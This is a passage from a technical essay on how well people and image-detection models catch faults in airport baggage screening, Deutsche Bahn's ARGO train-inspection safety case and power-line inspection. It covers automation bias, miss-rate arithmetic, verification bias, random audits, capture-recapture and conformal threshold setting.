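When a person does view every image, the detector's marks influence where they look. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysing data from 99 professional airport screeners. Each screener examined 534 images, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around 48 of the bombs (75%) and missed the other 16. It also drew 32 frames where there was no bomb.

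The groups differed only in where those 32 wrong frames appeared. One group saw them all on harmless bags. Another saw them all on bags that held a gun or a knife, but around a different item. A third group saw half of each. The screeners missed more knives when the frames drew attention to the wrong part of the bag.

They had been told in the instructions that this could happen. They also knew that the detector detected only explosives, so a frame did not indicate where a knife might be. Huegli and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with students in which the effect was stronger. Correct marks helped the students find knives, but they missed most of the knives when the mark was elsewhere in the image.

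The same wrong alarm could be useful under automated decision. If a detector mistakes a block of cheese for explosives in a bag that also contains a knife, staff inspect the bag and may well find the knife. Under on-screen resolution, a screener may correctly decide that the cheese is harmless and send the bag through with the knife still inside. Huegli and colleagues recommend automated decision or clear instructions to screeners for this reason.

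False alarms can also lead people to ignore correct alarms. In a simulated task with 122 screeners, one detector raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags, and only 30% of its alarms were correct. The screeners ignored about half of those correct alarms. At an airport, a much smaller share of alarms would be correct. If one bag in a million contained a bomb, a detector that caught 75% of bombs and raised false alarms on 7% of harmless bags would produce more than 90,000 false alarms for each correct one. At Marshall, Enbridge's staff dismissed real leak alarms after long experience with harmless ones.

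### How many misses a reviewer can catch

Operators often defend automated inspection by saying that a person is still involved. Whether that person catches faults the system misses depends on what they see and how carefully they look when there is no alarm. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking it, can make them look less carefully.

Suppose that a detector finds a share d of all threats. The reviewer acts on a share c of its correct alarms and finds a share u of the threats it missed. Together they detect

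d × c + (1 − d) × u

The invented figures below are for a detector that finds 90% of threats.

| Situation | c | u | Threats detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer searches every image carefully | 95% | 70% | 92.5% |
| Reviewer relies on the detector | 95% | 20% | 87.5% |
| Reviewer sees only the alarms | 95% | 0% | 85.5% |
| Reviewer has stopped believing the alarms | 50% | 70% | 52.0% |

A careful reviewer who sees every image catches most of the detector's misses. A reviewer who relies on the detector adds only 2 percentage points compared with never looking at the cleared images, although an organisation chart would show the same human in the loop in both cases. If the threats the detector misses are also hard for people to see, u will be low even for a careful reviewer. The last row is by far the worst, which suggests that operators should worry about ignored alarms at least as much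 as uninspected images.

People can quickly come to rely on a model. Analysts at the Ringhals nuclear plant went from distrusting the model to relying on it between one inspection and the next. Their reliance may have been justified, but within weeks or months it changed the value of having a person there, even if the formal procedure stayed the same.

People may also be most willing to hand over decisions when they cannot see the mistakes. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* describes an experiment on subway security in which one version of the system hid every image it classified as safe. Among participants using a system that was 90% reliable, this version earned the most trust. The analysis covered only 18 people, and its comparison of detection performance excluded the hidden-image version, so the experiment doesn't show whether that trust was deserved.

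Having a worker inspect before the model runs may offer some protection. San Diego Gas & Electric runs its image models only after a worker has inspected the pole, so the model's marks can't influence the worker's judgment. Workers who know that a model will check their work could still become careless, and this order saves no inspection time, though saving time is often the reason for buying the model.

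### Whether a filter improves attention

Supporters of automatic clearing rightly reply that removing most of the harmless images makes threats more common among the rest, and that people find a larger share of targets when targets are more common. The reviewer also has more time for each image. In the notation above, clearing images unseen loses (1 − d) × u but may increase c. The careful reviewer in the table already acts on 95% of correct alarms, and even a rise to 100% would not make up for the loss. For the reviewer who relies on the detector, a rise of about 2 percentage points, to 97%, would make up for it.

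A rise of 2 points is plausible. In the 2005 experiment, raising the prevalence from 1% to 10% reduced misses by 14 percentage points. Caruso and colleagues also found that the criterion shifted more when the difference in prevalence was larger. But they compared low prevalence with a prevalence of around 50%, and few of the studies used a prevalence below 1%. Neither result comes from a test of a filter. A filter also changes the difficulty of the task, because the harmless images it leaves are the ones that look most like threats.

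At an airport, filtering alone would leave threats very rare among the bags a reviewer sees. If one bag in a million contains a bomb and the detector flags 10% of bags, the prevalence among flagged bags is only about nine in a million. Planted images of threats could raise it much further. Thirty planted threats among 1,000 bags give a prevalence of about 3%, but the same thirty among 100 flagged bags give about 30%. Automatic clearing would therefore make it much easier to keep the reviewer alert, provided that the airport uses some of the time it saves to show planted images.

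Railways and power grids have more faults to find, so filtering could help more there. In the earlier example of a million images with 100 defects, the looser threshold passed on 95 defects at a prevalence of about 0.5%, and the stricter one passed on 80 at about 4%. If reviewers performed as people did in 2005, they would find at most about 66 of the 95, and between 56 and 67 of the 80. Their better attention at the stricter threshold would do little more than make up for the defects that the detector lost. Without a filter, the prevalence would be 0.01%, and a reviewer who could look at all million images would need to find about two-thirds of the defects to do as well. That seems optimistic, so the filter would probably improve the overall result.

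The improvement would vary by fault. Suppose the model for damaged power-line fittings, which found 98.6% of the common faults but only 20% of the worn hooks, flags 3% of all images. Common faults would then be about 33 times as common in the images a person sees as in the full set, but worn hooks only about seven times. The reviewer would get plenty of practice at finding rust and loose bolts but would still hardly ever see a worn hook.

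## Deutsche Bahn's safety argument for automatic train inspection

Deutsche Bahn (DB), Germany's national railway, has published part of the safety case for ARGO (Autonomous Inspection of Rolling Stock), its project to have a robot look for damage under trains. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An airport can measure how many weapons its screeners miss by adding images of guns to X-rays of real bags, but a railway has very few examples of dangerous damage to test a robot with. Before staff stop looking themselves, the railway therefore needs a broader argument that the robot is safe enough.

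Walter and Hegemann (2024), who both work for DB, describe the argument in the white paper *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*. They finished it in December 2024, and Europe's Rail, the EU body that funds rail research, published it on 30 June 2025.

### The robot under the train

Qualified staff inspect DB's high-speed trains by eye at intervals based on distance travelled. DB wants to automate part of this work on the outer shell and on the bogies, the frames that hold the wheels. ARGO is a robot that inspects parked trains from below. An operator controlled the prototype with a tablet. It had five cameras, one on an arm that could rotate fully and tilt through 180 degrees. DB tested how well the prototype moved in several workshops and under different trains. A version that would drive and take photographs automatically was still in development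 at the end of 2024.

Finding the faults in the photographs is harder. Conventional image processing can usually detect a part with the wrong dimensions. DB could not collect enough photographs of damage to train an ordinary classifier, so Walter and Hegemann propose a learned anomaly detector, like those considered earlier for power lines, to find dents, cracks, tears and discoloration. In their example, a torn electrical connection gets a high anomaly score.

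The wider European project also includes ARGO, a robot that the Italian operator Trenitalia patented and developed separately, according to Europe's Rail's *FP3*. In *Definition of Use Cases, including Innovation, Business Assessment, KPIs definition and roadmap*, Villalmanzo Resusta, Borinato and colleagues (2025) listed possible tasks for the project's underbody robot, such as spotting missing components and leaks and measuring brake pad thickness. They rated the robot at level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, with level 6 as the target, and planned field tests in Italy, Germany and the Netherlands for about the end of 2025.

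Europe's Rail's *Safety in the use of mobile robotics in the track area* (January 2026) reported that the partners had listed just over 100 risks of maintenance robots but had not yet formalised the list. One class of risk is that a robot gives staff wrong information that leads them to make an unsafe decision. None of these documents reports that DB has put ARGO into regular service.

### Five grades of inspection

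The decisions left to the robot determine how much the safety case has to prove. *Common Framework Orientations* (Joly, 2024), to which Hegemann also contributed, proposes five grades for inspection robots.

| Grade | Who inspects | What the safety case must show |
|---|---|---|
| IS0 | the robot checks things that don't affect safety, such as graffiti | little about the inspection itself |
| IS1 | a person, using the robot's photographs | people judge at least as well from photographs as from the train |
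| IS2 | a person, with a second opinion from software | people don't rely on the software too much |
| IS3 | software, which passes some cases to a person | the threshold for passing a case on is safe |
| IS4 | software alone | it does at least as well as a human expert |

IS2 is an advisory system, and IS3 is a screening system. Joly expects the underbody robot to reach IS2 within the project and the two higher grades only afterwards. The most difficult claim, that the software can safely clear parts nobody will look at, concerns a later stage, so the project is not meant to demonstrate it.

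Joly gives a good rule for screening brakes. A person inspects any brake that the robot can't both locate and confirm to be in working order, so a missing or blurred photograph leads to an inspection. An anomaly detector does not guarantee this, because it raises an alarm only when something looks unusual. If many brakes in the training photographs were covered in mud, another muddy brake will look normal to the detector, even if the mud hides a fault.

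### What Regulation 402/2013 requires

EU Implementing Regulation 402/2013 sets out a common method for assessing the risks of a change to the railway system. It applies here because the European standard for train maintenance plans refers to it. The railway first defines the system, including its purpose, limits and surroundings. A team with broad expertise then identifies the reasonably foreseeable hazards and records them in a hazard log. If a hazard's risk is not low enough to be broadly acceptable, the railway must control it in at least one of three ways.

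The railway can follow a code of practice, meaning established rules for that kind of system. It can compare the system with a reference system already in use and known to be safe. Or it can estimate the risk explicitly and argue that its own measures make the risk acceptable. The chosen measures become safety requirements, which the railway must demonstrate it has met before the change is accepted. If a measure proves inadequate or a new hazard appears, the railway has to reassess the risk. Joly adds that a significant change needs a report from an independent assessment body.

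DB first looked for a code of practice. For the conventional software, it chose a standard written for signalling and on-board systems, reasoning that a workshop inspection works like a sensor that checks the train at fixed intervals. For the learned models, a research institute searched the rules of the car, medical, aviation and rail industries and found nothing that covered the whole task.

Walter and Hegemann also knew of no suitable reference system. The Finnish company VR FleetCare has a scanner that looks for loose bolts, leaks, open hatches and broken springs, and Swiss Federal Railways has track inspection trains. Both systems assist staff, but Walter and Hegemann write that neither has proved reliable enough to replace manual inspection entirely. That left explicit risk estimation, the most demanding of the three methods because DB can't rely on anyone else's experience.

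### From the hazard log to a tree of claims

Experts from inside and outside the railway identified ways the ARGO system, its operation or the organisation around it could fail, then assessed the consequences and the level of risk. Hazards that involve AI and carry an unacceptable risk lead to requirements, which are grouped into twelve topics such as image coverage, image quality, labelling, synthetic data, testing and monitoring. Another topic, "information overflow", presumably concerns staff who receive more results than they can use.

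For each group, DB and the research institute drew a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of setting out safety arguments. The goal at the top is the claim to be shown. Below it, a strategy explains how to divide the goal into smaller ones, and the division continues until evidence can support each goal directly. Other symbols record context and assumptions, such as which trains the argument covers.

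In DB's version, the leaves of the tree are safety measures that the supplier must show it has carried out. For example, "Qualified staff label the photographs" counts as evidence only after someone attaches the labelling guide, the names and qualifications of the staff, and a check of their work.

DB has published only excerpts from its trees. The branch below therefore combines measures from several groups to show how an argument about one critical fault, a torn electrical connection, could run:

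- **Claim:** ARGO misses torn connections no more often than a qualified inspector does.
  - The photographs show every connection clearly enough.
  - The tests cover the conditions in which the robot will work.
  - The damage in the test photographs resembles real damage.
  - The labels on the photographs are correct.
  - In a side-by-side trial, the robot does at least as well as the staff.

All five supporting claims have to hold. For example, if a cable hides the connection from every camera position, even a perfect model will miss the tear.

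### How strong the evidence is

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for. Testing every combination of these conditions is rarely possible. Ten conditions, such as lighting, wetness and type of bogie, with four possible values each, give 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. Walter and Hegemann suggest pairwise testing, which can cover every pair of values at least once in a few dozen tests. They cite case studies in which many failures came from one condition or a combination of two, but that research dates from 2004 and concerns conventional software. An image model might well handle any two of water, poor light and an unusual bogie, yet fail when all three occur together.

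DB has few photographs of real breakages, so it needs artificial ones for testing. It can generate images with a model, edit existing photographs, or photograph a train after attaching objects to it and damaging parts on purpose. Walter and Hegemann want different techniques used for the training and test images, so that the inspection model can't score well by recognising how the images were made. They also want the artificial damage compared with real damage by qualified staff, measures of image similarity and software that detects fakes. These checks are sensible, but as with virtual flaws in ultrasonic scans, they can't show that the artificial damage covers every way a connection can tear.

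Maintenance staff will label the photographs according to a written guide and can choose "uncertain" instead of guessing. DB can measure how consistent they are with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 1,000 photographs as damaged, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 99% of the photographs. Chance alone would produce 98.02% agreement, because both people mark nearly everything as undamaged, so kappa is (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is much more informative than the raw percentage, but even a kappa of 1 doesn't show that the labels are right, because two people can overlook the same hairline tear.

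DB plans a "shadow experiment" in which the robot and a worker carry out the same inspections over a set period. It is meant to satisfy a railway principle that a new system should be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Fraunhofer IKS's *Thank you for traveling with AI* (2022) describes the same aim for E-Check, a related DB system that photographs trains as they pass slowly through a gate of cameras.

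The trial provides the only direct comparison with people, but it may contain very few critical faults. If ten torn connections turned up and the robot found all ten, the result could not rule out a miss rate of one in four, because a robot that typically misses 26% of such faults would still have about a 5% chance of finding all ten. Faults that both the robot and the worker miss won't be counted unless a more thorough inspection finds them.

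It is also unclear what "at least as safe" means when the robot and the worker make different mistakes. Suppose the robot finds 20 loose covers that the worker missed, but misses two cracked brake parts that the worker found. The robot has far fewer total misses. Walter and Hegemann leave the question to future research, but mention the possibility of letting finds make up for misses only between functions with the same safety integrity level, a grade for how reliable a safety function has to be. Loose covers then couldn't make up for cracked brake parts if the two have different grades, but a robot could still miss every example of one critical fault and make up for it by finding more of another with the same grade.

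The human benchmark is uncertain too. Walter and Hegemann cite theoretical error rates from 1993 and research on train drivers and dispatchers, and acknowledge that this work is of limited use for maintenance. The synthetic damage and the trial are the weakest parts of the argument because both depend on having enough examples of rare faults, whereas better photographs and labels mostly require effort.

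### How many misses a safety target allows

The published excerpts do not give the number of misses DB would accept. An aviation paper, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), shows how an engineer could derive such a limit. Its example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards an area closed off by a no-entry sign. A camera films the view ahead, and a neural network looks for the sign in 12 successive images. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them.

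Pai starts from the harm that a failure could cause. Aviation guidance sets lower probability limits for failures with worse effects. A faulty warning counts as minor because the pilots are also looking for signs, and the limit for minor failures is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai then divides this permitted risk among everything that could make the warning fail. After adjusting for the number of signs on an average flight, it concludes that the network and its confirmation rule must miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

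The next step is to turn this into a limit for a single image. The system misses a sign if the network fails in at least seven of the 12 images. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the images are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of missing the sign altogether:

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12.

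| Miss rate per image | Missed signs per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| 12.4% | 2 |
| 20% | 39 |

The network may therefore miss the sign in at most 12.4% of images, and Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. A system whose network misses the sign in one image in ten would miss only one sign in 20,000. Pai calculates that a test needs at least 26,393 independent images to show that the network's true miss rate is close enough to the measured one.

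A similar calculation for ARGO would also need the prevalence of the fault, because most trains have no torn connection. Suppose that one inspection in 10,000 involves a critical fault, and that the safety target is at most one undetected critical fault per million inspections. ARGO could then miss at most 1% of critical faults. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, it would have to detect 299 separate faults without a miss, the same number as for cracks in nuclear plants.

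### Five photographs of the same dirt

Pai's formula assumes that missing the sign in one image does not make missing it in the next more likely. This assumption accounts for most of the reassuring result. Suppose a robot takes five photographs of a torn connection, and the model misses the tear in 10% of photographs. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But if the misses happen because dirt covers the tear, the model will miss it in all five or in none, and the chance of missing it in all five stays at about 10%.

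Even if dirt causes only a small share of the misses, it can greatly raise the chance that the model misses a tear in all five photographs. In the table below, the model misses 10% of photographs in every row, and the rows differ only in the share of those misses caused by dirt hiding the tear in all five.

| Share of misses due to dirt | Chance of missing the tear in all five |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
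| One tenth | about 1 in 100 |
| Half | about 1 in 20 |
| All | 1 in 10 |

If dirt causes just a tenth of the misses, the tear is a thousand times more likely to be missed than it would be if the misses were independent. Taking 50 photographs instead of five would barely reduce the chance of missing it.

Pai acknowledges that successive images of a runway sign are not independent, but replies that the binomial model is only for setting the requirements and that engineers must test the finished system on realistic sequences of images. Pai is right about testing, but this means the 10% limit means little on its own. A network could miss one sign in ten in all 12 images, perhaps because something partly covers the sign, and detect the others every time. It would meet the 10% limit per image, yet the system would miss 1,000 signs in 10,000, which is 500 times the target. Another network might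 miss every sign in the six most distant images and detect it in the six nearest. It would miss the sign in half of all images, far over the limit, but the system would confirm every sign.

The only reliable test is therefore to count missed signs. Showing with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 2 in 10,000 signs would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss. Taking more images of each approach would not reduce that number, because images from the same approach are not independent.

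For ARGO, the equivalent is to count missed faults per inspection rather than per photograph. DB could photograph the same damaged parts clean, wet and dirty, and record how often every view misses the damage. The robot's movable arm can help when glare or a cable blocks one view, but dirt stuck to a part hides it from every angle. Washing the bogie first or feeling the connection by hand would then help more than taking extra photographs. Repeated inspections have the same limitation, because dirt that hides a tear at one inspection may still be there at the next.

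A human reviewer may not be independent of the model either. Someone who checks ARGO's photographs on a screen uses the same images as the model, dirt included, while a worker under the train can wipe the dirt off. This is a good reason to take Joly's condition for grade IS1 seriously, even though a person still makes every decision at that grade.

### When the decision comes before the argument

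Critics of safety cases object that an organisation usually writes one for a system it already wants to use, so its engineers look for evidence that the system is safe, and find it. The best-known example is the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

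The same concern has some grounds at DB. Walter and Hegemann open their white paper by calling the effectiveness of AI in railway maintenance "indisputable", although they later find no comparable system reliable enough to replace manual inspection. DB had also committed early to the related E-Check system. Silicon's *ICEs In The Cobot Workshop* reports an investment of €55 million and plans to equip five depots by 2025, while Fraunhofer IKS noted in 2022 that suitable standards did not yet exist. An organisation that has spent that much will find it hard to conclude that its staff should keep inspecting everything by eye. DB has not published the full trees, so outsiders can't check them for missing branches.

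Defenders reply that every organisation has such incentives, and that a structured argument at least makes its gaps easier to find. A critic can check very little in a statement that a model is "95% accurate", but can see from a tree which claim depends on which evidence. The white paper supports this reply fairly well, because it acknowledges that real breakage data are scarce, that it can't yet say how to compare the robot's misses with the worker's, and that human performance is hard to measure. A document meant only to reassure would probably have left these points out. The independent assessor can also reject the argument, at least in principle.

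The defenders are right that the tree is useful, but it protects against a decision already made only if some result could still change that decision. The shadow experiment is the obvious way to get such a result. If DB decides how to offset missed faults after seeing the data, it can pick the rule that makes the robot look as good as its staff. DB should instead publish the rule beforehand, along with the number of missed faults of each critical type that would keep people inspecting under the trains.

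## Checking what the system has cleared

A safety case mostly covers the period before a system goes into service. Once the system clears items that nobody else examines, the operator also has to find out how many faults it misses. Routine work doesn't provide that number, because staff check only the items the system flags.

### Why the records overstate the detection rate

Suppose a system flags 2,000 images and clears 100,000. Staff check the flagged images and confirm 200 faults. The cleared images contain another 100 faults that nobody knows about.

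| Faults that the operator counts | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Those in flagged images | 200 of 200 | 100% |
| Those, plus 10 misses that crews happen to notice | 200 of 210 | 95% |
| All faults | 200 of 300 | 67% |

The 95% is probably more misleading than the 100%, because the operator seems to have counted its misses.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 patients have a scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find disease in 50. They biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so the scan probably missed about 50 cases,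 not 5. Scaling up both groups gives an estimated detection rate of 57%.

Machine learning researchers call the same difficulty the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a lender that knows only whether the borrowers it approved repaid their loans. The lender can easily test a stricter model on its records, but not a more lenient one, because nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

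An operator can use old inspection records to count the false alarms a new model would remove, but not the faults it would find in images the old model cleared. If the new model flags 500 of those images, anywhere from 0 to 500 of them could show real faults. An operator that compares models only on its existing labels will therefore tend to prefer one that flags fewer images.

Retraining on these labels can make the model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a model retrained only on the labels its own decisions allow people to collect can end up as far as possible from the model that complete labels would produce. The paper's example resembles an inspection model that flags rust but not cracks, when cracks make up nine-tenths of the faults. Staff confirm the rust, and nobody labels the cracks. Retraining then pushes the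 model to the setting that gives cracks the lowest possible score, while complete labels would have pushed it to the opposite end of its range.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the unlabelled cases in the training data and making a worst-case assumption about their labels, within known limits. In a simulation of lending, this method performed nearly as well as training with complete labels. The limits are tighter when more is known about the unlabelled cases, so an operator would still benefit from examining some of them.

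### Random audits

The most direct check is to pick cleared items at random and have people examine them. If they examine n items and find no faults, the operator can be 95% confident that the fault rate among cleared items is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because, if a share p of the cleared items have a fault, the chance of finding none in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p ≈ 3/n.

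The table applies the rule to the 100,000 cleared images above, assuming the audit finds no faults and each image takes 30 seconds to check. The last column combines the limit with the 200 faults the system found.

| Images audited | Hours of work | Missed faults, at most | Detection rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 17% |
| 3,000 | 25 | 100 | 67% |
| 30,000 | 250 | 10 | 95% |

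An operator can audit 3,000 cleared images and find no faults even if the system misses a third of all faults. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 cleared images has a fault, the operator has to audit 30,000. It can spread that work over a year, provided that the model and the conditions stay the same. If the operator updates the model halfway through, the earlier audits no longer apply to the model in use.

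An audit that finds faults gives an estimate instead of a limit, but the estimate is often imprecise. Three faults in 3,000 images suggest about 100 in the whole set, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 20 to 290. The system's detection rate could then be between 41% and 91%.

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical studies. In their example, finding two missed cases among the 40 patients instead of one changes the estimated detection rate from 87% to 77%. They also discuss a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a 100% detection rate after correcting for verification bias. The study had found no missed cases, and a single one would have lowered the estimate to 70%. When an audit finds no missed faults, an operator should report the limit from the rule of three, since "100%" mostly reflects the small number of items checked.

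The arithmetic also assumes that the auditors find every fault in the images they examine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If auditors notice only 60% of the faults, 3,000 images count as 1,800, and the limit rises from 100 missed faults to 167. The share they notice may be lower than 60%, given how rare faults are among cleared images.

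Having several people examine each image may not solve this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment with labelling contests, concludes that redundancy is not enough when rare events distort people's judgment, and that organisations must also manage the feedback labellers receive. An operator could mix images with known faults into the audit, as airports do with planted guns, to keep the auditors alert and measure how many faults they notice.

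The auditors may also need something better than the original image. A second look at a photograph can reveal a visible crack that the model overlooked, but not a crack on the other side of the part. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks better than it is when researchers use a better method to verify its positive results than its negative ones. An operator that sends a crew to every alarm but audits cleared items only on a screen makes this mistake. Sending crews to a few hundred cleared poles would cost far more per item, but it would reveal faults that the photographs don't show.

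### Auditing the doubtful items first

In a random audit, reviewers spend most of their time on items that are obviously sound. Operators can find more faults by concentrating on images that scored just below the threshold or look unlike the training data.

Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 cleared images have doubtful scores and contain 80 of the 100 missed faults. The other 95,000 have very low scores and contain the remaining 20. The operator can audit 3,000 images and considers taking 2,000 from the doubtful group.

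| Audit | Faults found on average | Limit for the low-scoring group if the audit finds none there |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 at random | 3 | 100 |
| 2,000 doubtful and 1,000 low-scoring | 32 | 285 |

The weighted audit finds ten times as many dangerous faults, which a crew can now repair. To estimate the total number of faults, the operator weights each one found by the number of images that its audited image represents. A fault in the doubtful group counts as 2.5 faults, and one in the low-scoring group counts as 95.

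In return, the operator learns less about the images that the model cleared with confidence. It audits only 1,000 of them instead of about 2,850, so the limit for this group is almost three times as high. An operator that audited only doubtful images would have no limit for the confidently cleared ones.

*A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) describes a review of 635 images that a model had labeled with less than 75% confidence. Reviewers changed the existing human label on 106 of them, or 17%. These were errors in the human labels rather than the model's misses, but they suggest that low model confidence is a useful guide to which images to recheck.

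However, systems also sometimes clear faults with high confidence. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026) tested a model that gives each image a score between 0 and 1. Even with the threshold at 0.01, the model missed 10% of the cracks and raised false alarms in 20% of images. The missed cracks scored below 0.01, so an audit ordered by score would have reached them last. Looking for unusual images would help only if the crack made the image unusual. A reasonable compromise is to spend most of the audit on doubtful and unusual images but always include a random sample, large enough to put a useful upper limit on the rate of missed faults among the images left unaudited.

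### Comparing two detectors

An operator with two ways of finding the same faults can estimate how many both have missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals and people. Suppose the system found 200 faults, and inspectors who examined the same equipment without seeing its results found 150. They both found 120 of these faults, so the system found 80% of the inspectors' 150. If it also found 80% of all faults, there are 200 / 0.8 = 250 in total. Together the system and the inspectors found 230, so both missed about 20.

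In general, if the two methods find n₁ and n₂ faults and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

For small numbers, *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study of disease reporting, uses a version that is less biased:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

If one method finds six worn hooks, the other finds five, and two of those hooks are found by both, the simple formula estimates that there are 15 worn hooks in total and the corrected formula estimates 13.

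The estimated total can be much larger than the number of cases found. *Alzheimer's disease*, a study of one French department, compared a national database with 2,594 patients and a health insurance database with 3,824. The two databases shared 856 patients and contained 5,562 between them. The formula gave an estimated total of 11,588, which implies that more than half of the patients were in neither database.

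The calculation is valid only if the second method is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the first method found it. This assumption fails when both methods miss faults for the same reason. Suppose that, in the example with 250 estimated faults, another 50 are under dirt that hides them from both the camera and the inspectors. The three counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 250, but the true total is 300. The system therefore detects 67% of the faults, not 80%.

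Two models trained on the same images would probably share many blind spots. Using them takes little human work, because people need to check only the images that at least one model flags, but the estimate of missed faults would probably be far too low. Human inspectors also share blind spots to some extent. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* tested the method on real data from software inspections and found that it tended to underestimate the number of defects, especially with fewer than four inspectors.

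With only two lists of faults, it is hard to tell whether the sources are independent, and *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites the view that nobody can test this directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore strongly recommends using at least three sources. A third inspection method that relies on different physics, such as ultrasound alongside cameras and foot patrols, would be especially useful.

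The two methods can also be too different. American geometry cars and track inspectors mostly find different kinds of defect, so their lists would hardly overlap and the formula would produce a total that is far too high. Even if the comparison covers only geometry defects, crews repair what the car finds, so an inspector who arrives a week later can't find it again. The formula works only for faults that both can detect, and only if both inspect the track before anyone repairs it.

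### Searching old data after a fault turns up

Some missed faults are discovered only when a crew notices them during other work or the part fails. Operators can investigate each one to find out why it was missed and whether the same thing happened elsewhere.

Suppose a crew finds a badly worn hook on a tower that the system cleared three months earlier. The operator should first retrieve the old photographs and scores. If the wear isn't visible in any photograph, the drone needs a different camera position. A score of 0.45 against a threshold of 0.5 suggests that a slightly lower threshold would have caught the wear, whereas a score of 0.01 suggests a gap in the training data. A reviewer may also have dismissed the system's flag on the hook, in which case changing the model would not help.

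The next step is to search the archive for similar hooks by ranking its images by how closely they resemble the photograph of the worn hook, using the same kind of image comparison as an anomaly detector. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 instead would return far too many images. People could then examine the 2,000 closest matches. Once the search has produced enough examples, the operator can train a new model and run it on the whole archive. The operator should keep some of the examples out of training so that they can be used to test the model.

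Reviewing old records after an accident can uncover other problems. After the 2023 fence fire, Pacific Gas and Electric reviewed its records and found 43 cases of metal touching steel structures. Enbridge could have done a similar check after the Glenavon rupture, but it didn't redo its old calculations for Line 6B.

This kind of search needs data that operators may be tempted to delete because nothing seemed wrong. The scores cost almost nothing to store, since a million of them fill only a few megabytes. Images cost more, because a year of them would fill about 240 terabytes at the rate estimated earlier for Swiss Federal Railways. An operator that can't keep everything could keep the two most recent sets of images for each asset and a random sample of older ones.

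Faults found by chance are a poor basis for estimating the system's detection rate. Crews have already repaired most of the faults the system flagged, so those found later are nearly all ones it missed. They are also the faults that people notice easily or that cause a failure, so a search based on them will find more of the same kind.

### Running a new system in parallel

Misses are easiest to count before the system clears anything. In a parallel run, the new system analyses every item while people continue to inspect everything. People can then find faults that the system would have cleared, so the selective labels problem largely disappears. Deutsche Bahn's planned shadow experiment is a parallel run.

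In a parallel run, inspectors should check the same parts as the system without seeing its results, and someone should investigate every disagreement. If the system flags a part that the inspector passed, it may have raised a false alarm or found something the inspector missed. Parts that both clear remain unverified, so a random sample of those should also be audited.

The run has to last until it includes enough faults, however many images that takes. To show with 95% confidence that the system finds at least 95% of faults, it has to find 59 out of 59. If 1 image in 10,000 shows a fault, that takes about 590,000 images. If only 2% of the faults are worn hooks, showing the same for worn hooks alone would take almost 30 million images.

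Testing a model on old data can shorten the wait. D'Amour points out that a model, unlike a person, can be run on past cases to see what it would have decided. An operator with several years of images that people examined in full could test a new model on them within days. Operators therefore have good reason to archive such images before switching to screening, because afterwards nobody will examine every image. But the archive will show faults the inspectors missed as sound equipment, and the old images may come from different cameras, so a shorter parallel run on current images is still necessary.

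An operator can move gradually from inspecting everything to inspecting only flagged items. It could first let the system clear parts whose failure would do little harm. The operator could also continue full physical inspections of a randomly chosen 3% of its assets indefinitely.

### Setting a threshold for a chosen miss rate

Audits and parallel runs measure how many faults a system misses at its current threshold. With conformal risk control, the operator instead chooses an acceptable miss rate, and the method calculates a threshold to meet it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) for any kind of error that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. Missed faults fit this description because lowering the threshold never causes a new miss.

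The operator needs a calibration set of n real faults that the model did not train on, together with the model's score for each. It then picks the highest threshold at which

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the acceptable miss rate. With 199 faults and a target of 5%, the threshold may miss at most nine of them, because (9 + 1) / 200 = 5%.

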